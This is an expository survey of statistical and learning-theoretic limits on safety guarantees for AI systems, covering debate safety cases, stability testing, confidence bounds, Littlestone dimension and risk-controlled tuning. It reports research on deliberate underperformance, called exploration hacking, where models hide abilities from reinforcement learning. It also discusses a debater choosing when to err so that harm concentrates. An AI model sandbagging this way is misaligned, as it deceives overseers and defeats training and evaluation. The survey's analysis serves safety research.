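| At equilibrium, answers are mostly correct | Stability ρ and the resulting error rate ε′ | Anyone can calculate ρ if the combining rule is explicit. If a person weighs the evidence informally, nobody can. |
| Training gets close to equilibrium | Distance from the equilibrium payoffs | Nobody yet. Developers see the rewards of arguments the system tried, not of those it never tried. |
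| Errors stay rare during use | Error rate ε and retraining interval k | Developers set k, but can estimate ε only on questions with checkable answers. |
| Single errors are tolerable | Z, the number of bad actions needed for serious harm | Security experts can estimate it by imagining attacks. |

The last link compares Z with the expected number of bad actions. Suppose Z is 25, ε is 1% and the system takes 1,000 actions per run, so that it averages 10 bad actions per run. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in 20,000 will contain 25 or more. But a system that chooses when to err could make 25 errors in 40% of its runs and none in the rest, with the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They also reset the data center between runs so that errors can't accumulate.

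The first link also needs reliable judges. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but admit that accuracy there may not carry over to other questions. They conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

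### Testing stability by perturbation

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did most of the work on this safety case. In its research agenda, the institute's alignment team favors "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thinks that tests of current models alone may be too weak and that full formal verification may be too hard. It wants to combine asymptotic guarantees with evidence that real training gets close to the limit they describe, but says it is still far from such a safety case. In 2026, some of its researchers left to help found Resolution, a nonprofit that holds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and continues in this direction.

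The team has no proof of stability. The safety case leaves the space for this evidence blank because Buhl and colleagues "are not yet sure how to support this claim". The agenda lists two ways forward. Researchers could look for theorems for turning unstable computations into stable ones, or test whether small changes to an argument's inputs change its conclusion, with both people and AI systems as subjects.

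Such experiments can measure how stable the tested arguments are on average and give a lower limit on ρ. If testers change each subclaim in at most 1% of trials and the conclusion still flips in half of them, ρ is at least 50. But the experiments cannot give an upper limit. If each of the 66 favorable studies is overturned independently with probability 10%, the majority flips about once in 5,000 tries, which looks extremely stable. But if errors come in batches of exactly 17, the majority can flip 39% of the time even though each study is still wrong only 10% of the time. The theorem has to cover such batches because Bob chooses the probabilities that favor him. Training also changes the arguments Alice makes, so results from earlier arguments may not apply to later ones.

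The team expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, such as an opening reformulation of the problem that invalidates the rest of the argument if it is wrong. This is less of a worry under the corrected definition, because adding one such indispensable subclaim to the drug example raises ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9. ρ becomes large when many subclaims could each overturn the conclusion.

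### Exploration hacking

Even with stable arguments, the guarantee covers only debaters who play nearly as well as they can. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occurs during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study models that exploit this. They define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the result. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. If the model never produces its best answer, the method can't reinforce it, and the reward levels off just as it would if training had succeeded.

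Convergence proofs usually rule this out by treating the learner as passive. GOLF's regret bound, for example, holds because the algorithm has to follow the most promising candidate. A language model generates its own attempts, so whether it explores depends on the behavior that training is supposed to correct. In a debate, Bob might recognize Alice's false claims but never give them a low probability. Her payoff would then stay high, and developers who rely on that payoff would conclude that she is honest.

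Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. The models kept these abilities hidden through further reinforcement learning while still doing well on related tasks. Monitoring detected the underperformance, and supervised training on good examples quickly restored the abilities. The researchers had built in the resistance, so this doesn't show that models develop it by themselves, although current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they knew enough about their training. Supervised training is hard to apply to debate, because if people can't write the winning arguments, they have no good examples to train on.

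Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards, and say that nobody knows how to get them. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and measure the reward of the best one, but this gives only a lower limit on the reward that was possible. Another is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence that she was not holding back, but her reward could also hardly fall because Bob was holding back.

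### Debaters who hold nothing back

A debater may never learn a winning strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the opponent replies, but with the weak one, the judge accepts whichever answer the reply supports. The debaters don't know which argument is strong. With probability 1/4, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent's reply supports that answer, the judge approves it, and the first debater never has a reason to change.

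An opponent that only minimizes its worst-case losses may reply this way, because in the worst case it loses every debate whatever it says. If it instead minimizes the losses it could have avoided, it always contradicts, and the first debater finds the truth after 1.5 failed attempts on average. But in another example, such opponents can end up with half of all answers wrong, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

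Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, D, as the most mistakes that the best predictable pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, on some problems every learner must make on the order of k · D mistakes. With D = 100 and 1% wrong verdicts, that is on the order of one mistake per debate. In one of the problems Lechner and colleagues construct, the wrong verdicts are random and still cause at least 1.5 mistakes each on average, although Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training. D depends on which judges the debaters consider possible, and the result also assumes that the real judge is among them.

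There is little experimental evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts, using a stronger language model in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's reward was mostly negative. Provers often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the problem is not only one of scale. This is hard to judge because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy. The smallest prover also barely changed during training, so its results are weak evidence about where a debater that does learn would end up.

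## Which unknown constants can be bounded from data

Data can bound a constant from above only if the user already knows something that limits what the data could have missed. The reason is easiest to see in a 1956 theorem about averages. In debate, experiments can show that a debater's argument is unstable, but not that it is stable. Data also give lower bounds, but no useful upper bounds, on the RKHS norm in SafeOpt and on the coverability of an environment.

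### Averages without a known range

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 measurements of a loss, all near 1, and wants an upper bound on the average loss that holds with 95% confidence. The analyst does not know how large a loss can get. A second source of data could produce the same losses, except that one in 100,000 is 10 million, which raises the average by 100. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 measurements from this second source include no such loss, in which case the analyst cannot distinguish them from measurements from the first.

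A method that is valid for both sources must report at least 101 for the second source 95% of the time. Only 1% of samples from that source contain the huge loss, so at least 94% of the time the method reports 101 or more from a sample without it. The method must then also report 101 or more at least 94% of the time for the first source, whose true average is 1. If the rare loss is 10 billion instead, the method must report 100,000. The rare loss can be arbitrarily large, so no finite bound is high enough.

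Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved this for any set of distributions that meets three conditions: every distribution in the set has a finite mean, every number is the mean of one of them, and every mixture of two of them is also in the set. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) summarizes the result as "we can get a confidence set, but not a useful one". The result also covers methods that decide during sampling how much data to collect.

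A finite bound requires a further assumption. In *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, Romano and Wolf (2000) construct intervals for outcomes with a known range. *Can we have it all?* (2025) allows an unlimited range but restricts the moments, which are averages of powers of the outcome and determine, for example, the variance. If the variance is at most 100, Chebyshev's inequality puts the average of 1,000 measurements within 1.5 of the true average at least 95% of the time. A one-in-100,000 loss of 10 million would add a billion to the variance, but a sample without such a loss would not show this. The user therefore needs a limit on the variance instead of the range.

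A weaker assumption is enough for a lower bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that outcomes are never negative, and allows infinite variance. By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is at most 1, losses of 100 or more occur at most 1% of the time. Frequent large losses therefore show that the average is above 1, but small losses never show that it is below 1.

### Steepness and the number of peaks

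The same argument applies to the Lipschitz constant. Suppose someone measures a function at 1,000 random points between 0 and 1 and gets the same value every time. The function could still have a spike of height 1 that covers only 1/100,000 of the interval and has sides with a slope of 200,000. There is a 99% chance that all 1,000 points miss it. A narrower spike is steeper and even easier to miss. Such a spike also raises the function's RKHS norm, if the function still belongs to the space.

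Data do give a lower bound on a function's steepest slope. If two readings differ by 3 at settings 0.1 apart, the function has a slope of at least 30 somewhere between them. If each reading can be off by up to 0.5, the slope is still at least 20.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives a general method for bounding unknown constants from one side. One example is the number of peaks, or modes, in a distribution. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the share of samples below any given level differs from the true share by at most about 0.043, for all levels at once. The statistician finds the smallest number of peaks among all distributions this close to the data. If that number is three, then with 95% confidence the true distribution has at least three peaks.

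Data can give a lower bound on the number of peaks in a distribution but not an upper bound, because adding tiny peaks hardly changes the distribution, while removing a large peak requires a large change. The same method gives a lower bound on any quantity that a small change to the distribution can raise a lot but lower only a little. Without further assumptions, the mean of an unbounded outcome lacks this property, since rare extreme values can move it far in either direction. *Median Regularity and Honest Inference* (2022) lists the mean among quantities with no useful interval, and the number of peaks among those with one-sided intervals.

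A lower bound can show that a guess is too low. If an engineer runs LoSBO with an assumed maximum slope of 10 degrees per turn and two readings imply a slope of 12, the safety theorem does not apply. The assumption may still be false even if no pair of readings contradicts it.

### Unknown smoothness

Statisticians who estimate a whole curve usually assume that it is smooth. The degree of smoothness they assume determines the width of the confidence band, the region that should contain the curve. Low showed in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (1997) that, for the usual smoothness classes, statisticians cannot instead use the data to make the band narrow for smooth curves and wide for rough ones.

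Low considers a probability density at a single point. Suppose the density has k derivatives and the k-th is at most M. With n samples, the best interval that is valid for all such densities has a length of order

M^(1/(2k+1)) · n^(−k/(2k+1)).

This interval is needlessly long if the true derivative is far below M, and it often misses the true value if the derivative is far above M. For k = 1 and a million samples, its length is of order 0.01, while an interval of about 0.001 is possible for very smooth densities. Low proved that an interval valid for all densities with k = 1 must have length of order 0.01 at this sample size, even when the true density is infinitely smooth.

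The reason is again a hidden bump. With a million samples and a density of about 1, roughly 10,000 samples land in a stretch of width 0.01. This number varies by about 100 by chance. A bump 0.01 high adds at most 100 more, so we cannot reliably detect it from the data. To prove this rigorously, Low takes the density with the bump, the density without it and all mixtures of the two. A 95% interval has to contain the true value for each of them. Since these densities are hard to tell apart from the data, each value between the two extremes must be in the interval nearly 95% of the time. The average length of the interval is therefore nearly 95% of the height of the bump.

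An estimate of the curve, unlike the band around it, can adapt to unknown smoothness. Standard methods estimate a smooth curve about as accurately as if the statistician had known it was smooth. But Low warns that it may be "impossible to make a data dependent claim on how well you ...". A practitioner can therefore have an excellent controller or predictor but no valid way to show how good it is.

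Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, describe a way around the theorem that is of little use. For any fixed curve, one can construct a band that is narrow when it should be and eventually reaches 95% coverage, but the sample size needed to reach that coverage depends on the unknown curve. They call such a band "dishonest" because nobody with a fixed amount of data can tell whether it is enough.

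### Assumptions that make adaptation possible

Hoffmann and Nickl also show that a valid adaptive band requires ruling out rough curves that lie too close to smooth ones. With a million samples and curves that have one derivative, "too close" means a distance of order 0.02. They argue that this excludes little, since a natural way of generating rough curves at random almost never produces an excluded one. But an engineer with one machine still has to assume that its response is not one of the excluded curves. The bands also require a limit B on how rough the curve may be at the assumed number of derivatives, and B "cannot reliably be estimated without additional assumptions".

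Another condition, self-similarity, requires the curve to be about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. The statistician can then measure the roughness at a coarse scale, where data are plentiful, and extrapolate. A constant ε sets how closely the scales must match. Under such a condition, the bands in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) need no limit on the curve's roughness, but the user has to choose ε and a second parameter. According to the paper, earlier bands without such parameters involve the same choice implicitly, because they are valid only for curves that satisfy the condition for some ε.

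Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, calculated what this costs. Any band that adapts to a range of curves must be wider than the ideal one by a factor of order

ε^(−1/(2γ+1)),

where γ is the curve's smoothness, roughly its number of derivatives. For γ = 1, a cautious ε of 0.001 makes the band about ten times as wide. That is also what a statistician without self-similarity would get by assuming a limit on the derivative 1,000 times too high. The band can't adapt to ε either. If the user allows for curves with a small ε, the band is wide for all curves. Recent work still relies on constants of this sort. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (2026) adapts to an unknown degree of smoothness but takes as known the limit on roughness and the limits on how unevenly the inputs are spread.

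Knowing the curve's shape is more practical. If a drug's effect never falls as the dose rises, and it is 0.3 at 10 milligrams and 0.4 at 20, then it must stay between 0.3 and 0.4 at every dose in between, which rules out a spike there. Low noted that confidence intervals for such monotone curves can adapt to some kinds of unknown smoothness. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) gives a procedure that adapts to how flat a dose-response curve is. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) extends this to confidence bands and also handles convex curves.

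If a machine's temperature only rises as the dial is turned up, a safe reading at one setting proves that all lower settings are safe, without a Lipschitz constant. It does not establish whether higher settings are safe. That the temperature only rises is itself a membership assumption, but physics can sometimes justify it, whereas physics rarely supplies a number such as ε.

### Variance and mixing time

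Data can bound some constants from above without a guess. The variance is one, provided that the range is known. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it gives the same error for parcels that nearly always arrive intact as for parcels that arrive either perfect or destroyed. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound of 2009 uses the variance V of the sample instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the sample average is at most

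√( 2V ln(4/δ) / n ) + 7R ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where R is the range. With 18,400 parcels and R = 1, Hoeffding's inequality gave an error of 0.01. If their damages have a standard deviation of 0.01, the new bound is about 0.0008.

Practitioners don't need to know the true variance, because the sample variance is itself an average of quantities with a known range. It can underestimate the true variance by only a limited amount, and the second term of the formula covers that amount. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* notes that simply substituting the sample variance for the true one in an older formula does not always give a valid interval.

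The formula therefore still needs R. In the earlier rare-fire example, a sample without fires has a tiny variance, so with R = 1 the bound is far too low. With R = 10,000, the second term is about 5.6, well above the 0.1 that fires add to the average. Reducing the error to 0.01 then takes about 110 million parcels, compared with 1.8 trillion under Hoeffding's inequality.

The mixing time of a Markov chain can also be bounded from data, though this is less obvious. A Markov chain is a Markov decision process without actions or rewards, so it moves at random from state to state. Its mixing time is roughly the number of steps until its starting point no longer matters. Anyone who learns from one long run needs this number, because successive observations resemble each other and so provide less information than independent ones.

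Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári's *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run, without knowing any of the chain's probabilities in advance. The chain must have finitely many states and be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back.

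Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and over 10,000 steps it spends 5,000 in each condition and leaves each one 100 times. The estimated probability of a change is then 2% per step in both directions. For two states, the relaxation time, which largely determines the mixing time, is 1 divided by the sum of the two probabilities, or 25 steps. Each probability is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, so the relaxation time is between roughly 21 and 31 steps. At 25 steps, the 10,000 observations estimate how often the machine works about as precisely as 200 independent ones would.

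The run can provide an interval for the mixing time because the transition probabilities determine it, and the run shows how well each of them is known. If the chain has rarely visited a listed state, the interval stays wide. An observer with a finite list of states can see which ones the run has missed, but can't see a spike that falls between two measurements. The interval can be wrong if the machine has a third condition that is not on the list, such as a failure from which it never recovers.

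### Guessing and doubling

When nobody can bound a constant in advance, an algorithm can start with a low guess and double it whenever the data contradict it. Suppose the true value is 100 and each attempt takes work proportional to the guess. Starting from 1, the algorithm tries 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and these add up to 255. In general, the last guess is less than twice the true value and all the guesses together are less than four times that value, so the algorithm does at most four times the work it would have done if it had known the constant.

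Data can correct a wrong guess about a constant only if the learner can detect the error. A reward outside the assumed range is easy to notice, but a learner that assumes too much smoothness may never find out. Suppose a learner adjusts a dial and assumes that the reward changes slowly with the setting. It tests a few settings far apart and then stays near the best one. If the reward has a narrow, higher peak between two of the tested settings, the learner never finds it and sees nothing that contradicts its assumption. It could check by testing many more settings, but if the reward does change slowly, those trials are wasted.

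Locatelli and Carpentier proved in 2018 that a bandit algorithm that doesn't know how smooth the reward is cannot always match one that does. Suppose that, at a distance x from the best setting, the reward falls by at most a multiple of x in a smooth problem and at most a multiple of √x in a rough one. An algorithm that knows which kind it faces can keep its regret over T rounds to order T^(2/3) in smooth problems and T^(3/4) in rough ones. Their lower bound implies that an algorithm that achieves the first rate on smooth problems has regret of at least order T^(7/9) on some rough ones. Over a million rounds, that is about 46,000 instead of 32,000, ignoring constant factors. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) shows that self-similarity removes this penalty, up to logarithmic factors, in the cases the paper covers.

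A 50% increase in regret is a moderate penalty for not knowing the smoothness, but a wrong guess does a different kind of harm if it leads to an unsafe act. If the true slope is 100 and the guess starts at 1 and doubles each time, the first seven guesses are too low, and each may be corrected only after the machine crosses its limit. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt too small a norm, the only sign of the mistake was likewise an unsafe trial. One unsafe trial among a million good ones may have little effect on average regret, but it violates a guarantee that no trial is unsafe.

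Starting with a high guess and halving it would avoid accidents, but the algorithm would need evidence that each lower guess is still at least as large as the true constant, and data cannot provide such an upper bound. Doubling therefore suits simulators, recommendations and other settings where mistakes do little harm, and is least suitable for safety-critical applications.

### Littlestone dimension

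Some constants are out of reach even with complete data. One is the Littlestone dimension, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can be sure not to exceed in the following game. The learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. In each round, an opponent names an item, the learner predicts whether the correct rule answers yes or no, and the opponent reveals the correct answer. The opponent may choose items and answers to cause as many mistakes as possible, as long as at least one candidate fits all the answers.

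Suppose there are seven items in a row and eight candidates. The first candidate answers yes from item 1 on, the second from item 2 on, and so on up to the eighth, which always answers no. The opponent starts with item 4, for which four candidates answer yes and four answer no. Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent declares it wrong, and four candidates remain. The opponent halves the list twice more in the same way, so the learner makes three mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is 3. For the safe with 10,000 possible codes, the dimension is only 1, because a learner that always predicts "no" errs once, on the correct code.

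The dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. A learner can always predict what most of the remaining candidates predict, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. With a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes. Anyone with the list of candidates can therefore calculate an upper bound on this constant, unlike the norm in SafeOpt.

The exact value is much harder to compute. Given a complete table of every candidate's answer for every item, known methods take about n^(log n) steps, where n is the size of the table. That is slower than polynomial time but faster than the exponential time that the hardest search problems seem to require. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) proves that even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the true value takes almost this long, under a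 widely held assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles.

*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) strengthened the result under related assumptions, showing that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows more slowly than log n. Since the dimension is at most about log n, a program that always answers "one" has almost as good a guarantee as any polynomial-time method. Computing the dimension exactly is harder still when the input is a program that computes the table's entries instead of the table itself.

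Manurangsi and Rubinstein point out that an efficient learner cannot in general compute the optimal mistake bound in advance, but might still play optimally. The opponent also cannot efficiently find the worst items, because doing so would reveal the dimension. They suggest this may mean that counting worst-case mistakes is too pessimistic.

### Does this make alignment unpredictable?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply these results to language models. They treat each possible response as a rule that determines which tokens (pieces of words) belong to it. One of the safe responses is the safest reply to a given harmful request. As the model writes, it predicts whether each token belongs to that reply, and every wrong prediction counts as a mistake. For an optimal learner, the worst-case number of mistakes equals the Littlestone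 dimension of the set of safe responses.

Since nobody can efficiently approximate this dimension in general, Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make. They call this "safety symmetry" because responsible users and attackers face the same obstacle. Both can only prompt the model and ask whether a given token is part of a given safe response. Neither can work out the full set of safe responses, so an attacker cannot plan precisely how to break them. Spelda and Stritecky therefore recommend keeping those responses secret. If the public helps decide how a model should behave, they recommend that developers publish the preferences but train on a separate, private set of responses.

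The hardness results do not establish this for any actual model. They show that no efficient method works on every table, and the proofs use tables built to encode difficult puzzles. Other tables are easy, like those for the eight rules and the 10,000 codes. Spelda and Stritecky describe a set of safe responses built from such a puzzle, but give no evidence that ordinary safety training produces a set like that. Secrecy would also need the stronger kind of hardness that cryptographers want, where randomly generated instances are hard, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in nearly every other case.

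A language model also need not follow the optimal algorithm in their proof. For any other learner, the Littlestone dimension is only a lower bound on the worst-case number of mistakes, as they acknowledge. A developer who knew that the dimension was 5 could not conclude that the model would make at most 5 mistakes. The optimal algorithm also has to be told after each token whether its prediction was right, and nobody gives a chatbot this information while it is writing an answer.

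Spelda and Stritecky's examples don't test the theory either. They asked GPT-4o what follows from the hardness of the Littlestone dimension, chose a 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer, and set the mistake bound at 13 to match its length. When they attached the paper to the prompt, GPT-4o began its answer with that exact sentence. They count this as a correct prediction of at least 13 mistakes, although the model had given the answer they wanted. Without the attachment, GPT-4o gave a 54-token answer, which they assign to a set of safe responses with a dimension of 54. Such a set would need at least 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) responses, too many to write down in the table that the hardness result assumes.

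Attackers don't need to know the dimension, because they can try many prompts and keep one that works. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which automatically generated attacks worked on several models. In one of their own examples, a false hint in the prompt was enough to produce an answer they consider unsafe.

Developers can also measure the failure rate without knowing the Littlestone dimension, however hard it is to compute. If people judge each response as safe or unsafe, about 18,400 randomly chosen requests are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. The estimate applies only to the kinds of requests in the sample, and attackers will look for other kinds.

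## Tuning on held-out data: which guarantee survives

A developer can measure the failure rate of one finished system by running enough random trials. Tuning complicates this because the developer tries many versions, and the one with the best record may have been lucky. Known statistical corrections account for that luck and give the tuned constant a valid guarantee, but this guarantee covers much less than the theorem in which the constant originally appeared.

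### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats tuning as a series of statistical tests. Suppose a filter assigns a risk score to each chatbot request and blocks every request that scores above a threshold. A failure is a harmful request that gets through, and the developer wants failures on at most 1% of all requests. People have labeled 1,000 requests that were held out when the filter was built.

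The developer first lists N candidate thresholds, say 100, without looking at the held-out requests. For each threshold, the developer counts the failures k among the n held-out requests. The next step is to calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly the limit α:

p = Σ (n choose i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k.

A threshold passes if p ≤ δ/N. The developer may pick any threshold that passes, for example the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true failure rate of at most α.

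Each unacceptable threshold passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. Because this bound covers all the passing thresholds at once, the developer can reuse the same data to choose among them. If the loss takes values other than 0 and 1 but has a known range, a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality replaces the binomial formula.

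Without the division by N, testing many settings could make it likely that at least one passes by luck. Suppose 100 settings each fail 0.3% of the time, and each gets its own 1,000 trials. Each setting has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 99.4%.

When there are no failures, p is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the smallest limit a setting can pass is 1 − (δ/N)^(1/n). The table shows how much choosing among N settings raises this limit at 95% confidence.

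| | One preset value | Choice among 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials without a failure | 0.30% | 0.76% |
| Failures allowed in 1,000 trials for a limit of 1% | 4 | 1 |
| Trials without a failure needed for a limit of one in a million | 3.0 million | 7.6 million |

The number of candidates matters little because the bound grows only with its logarithm. Even with a million candidates, the bound after 1,000 trials would be 1.7%. Certifying that failures are rare takes many more trials. For one preset value and a limit of one in a million, it takes 3.0 million trials if none fail and 4.7 million if one does.

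Developers can avoid the correction if they know roughly which settings are safer. Before seeing the data, they order the settings from strictest to loosest. They then test each at the full δ and stop at the first that does not pass. This procedure can certify an unacceptable setting only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. If 100 settings in a row have no failures, the bound for the last one is still 0.3%. Any order is valid, but a bad order ends the search early.

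Ordinary tuning often fails to keep risk within the chosen limit. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies models that decide whether to allow an input or discard a document. The limit applies to the share of mistakes among the allowed inputs or discarded documents. One simple method treats the model's stated probabilities as accurate, and another picks a threshold whose observed risk is within the limit. On test data, these methods exceeded the limit in roughly half of all cases, compared with 7.8% for Learn then Test with δ = 10%.

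*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports an even larger difference. The experiment chose among 12 settings of an image classifier with an error limit of 20%. Ordinary tuning, which picks the setting with the lowest observed error, broke the limit in 53% of runs, while Learn then Test broke it in 3%. This gap is hard to explain, because the paper's version of Learn then Test also picks the lowest observed error among the settings that pass. Whenever Learn then Test picks a setting, ordinary tuning would pick the same one, so the advantage of Learn then Test must come from runs where it certified nothing. In the one run shown in detail, both methods would choose a setting with an observed error of 16.1%, well under the limit.

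The test can fail to certify any threshold. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to decide which of a language model's answers to accept. With one way of using the data, it certified a threshold for only 12 of 20 random splits. Other researchers apply the same kind of test to text generation itself, as in *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies whole sets of generation settings at once.

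### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control, a popular alternative, gives a weaker guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies it to a language model that solves problems and submits an answer only if a score passes a threshold. Suppose the developer has 300 problems with known answers and wants wrong submissions on at most 6.5% of problems. The method sets the threshold so that at most 18 of the 300 would be wrong submissions. If a new problem comes from the same source, it is equally likely to be any of the combined 301. Counting the new problem, at most 19 of the 301 can be wrong submissions, so the expected rate is at most 19/301, or 6.31%.

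That figure is an average over all the sets of 300 problems the developer might have drawn. If the model makes enough mistakes for the limit to matter, about 42% of those sets lead to a threshold whose true rate is above 6.5%. Learn then Test with δ = 5% would allow only 12 wrong submissions for a preset threshold, but it would limit the chance of a true rate above 6.5% to 5%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that Learn then Test certifies the policy the developer deploys. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests the stricter guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough data.

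Standard conformal risk control also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This assumption fails when the loss is the share of false claims in an answer, since removing a true claim raises that share. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the risk can then exceed its target by an amount of order √(ln m / n) for m settings and n data points. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 7 percentage points for 100 settings and 1,000 data points. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on a bound on the stability of the tuning procedure, which is another constant that the user doesn't know and that the paper estimates from data.

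### What the new guarantee covers

A certificate from held-out data is narrower than SafeOpt's theorem, which covers every trial of a run for every function whose norm is within the bound. The certificate covers only the average failure rate of the setting the developer chose, on the distribution the developer sampled. But the developer does not need to know a norm, a slope or a coverage coefficient, and the true function does not have to belong to any particular class.

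With enough trials on randomly drawn functions, SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 2.5 would pass a test for a limit of 1% on average, even though it far exceeds that limit on the worst function.

The certificate also limits the failure rate but not the total number of failures. At a certified rate of 0.3%, a million requests may produce 3,000 failures, all of which may affect the same group of users. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that the guarantee does not ensure that performance is equal under all conditions or that the chosen setting is the best one.

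### How the certificate can fail

The certificate depends on four assumptions of its own: deployment resembles the trials, someone can recognize a failure, nobody reuses the data without correcting for the reuse, and failures during the trials are acceptable.

A change in the mix of requests is enough to make the held-out data unrepresentative. Suppose a filter fails on 20% of requests about one topic. If this topic makes up 1% of the held-out data, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. If it grows to a quarter of all requests, it adds 5 points. A change in the system has the same effect. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* covers only the complete frozen pipeline, from generating answers to searching for proofs, so a developer who updates the model needs new trials. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts among the field's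 open problems.

Sometimes the tuned system itself causes the shift. A bank that loosens its lending rule may change how people spend and borrow, so the data it collected under the old rule no longer describe its customers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle this by starting with the safest threshold and loosening it in steps, with new data at each step. The bank may move from the old threshold to a new one if

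observed loss at the new threshold + confidence margin + τ · (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α.

The last term on the left covers the change in customers' behavior only if τ is larger than a sensitivity constant γ, the steepest rate at which the distribution of losses can shift as the threshold moves. Much like the slope in LoSBO, γ is a Lipschitz constant of the unknown environment. Suppose the limit is 10% and the observed loss plus the margin is 6%. With τ = 0.5, the bank may lower its threshold by 0.08. If γ is really 1, that step can raise the true loss to 14%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is "typically unknown" and suggest using knowledge of the field to pick a high enough τ.

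People can't always judge whether a result is a failure, and having them check is expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the results. If the grader misses half of all failures, a certified failure rate of 0.3% is really 0.6%, and a developer who doesn't know how many the grader misses has no bound on the true rate. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a correction that uses a smaller set of correct labels. Suppose the grader marks 2% of 100,000 answers as failures. In a random sample of 1,000 answers that people also checked, the grader marked 1.8% as failures and the people marked 3%. The corrected estimate is 2% + (3% − 1.8%), or 3.2%.

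This estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, although a poor grader makes it noisier. In a test with an artificial grader that was fairly accurate by design, the method certified 94% of the acceptable settings using 80 correct labels, compared with 59% without the grader. But the method needs some correct labels, so it does not help with questions nobody can judge.

Reusing data is an easy mistake. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies how often a model's confident decisions disagree with a reference. Its reported results use the same data to build the list of thresholds and to test them, but the exact guarantee applies only to a variant that splits the data. Development teams may also fail a test, change the system and try again. If ten versions are all unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing, with new data for each test,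 the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the team reuses the same data, the chance can be higher because the team can fix the specific failures it has seen.

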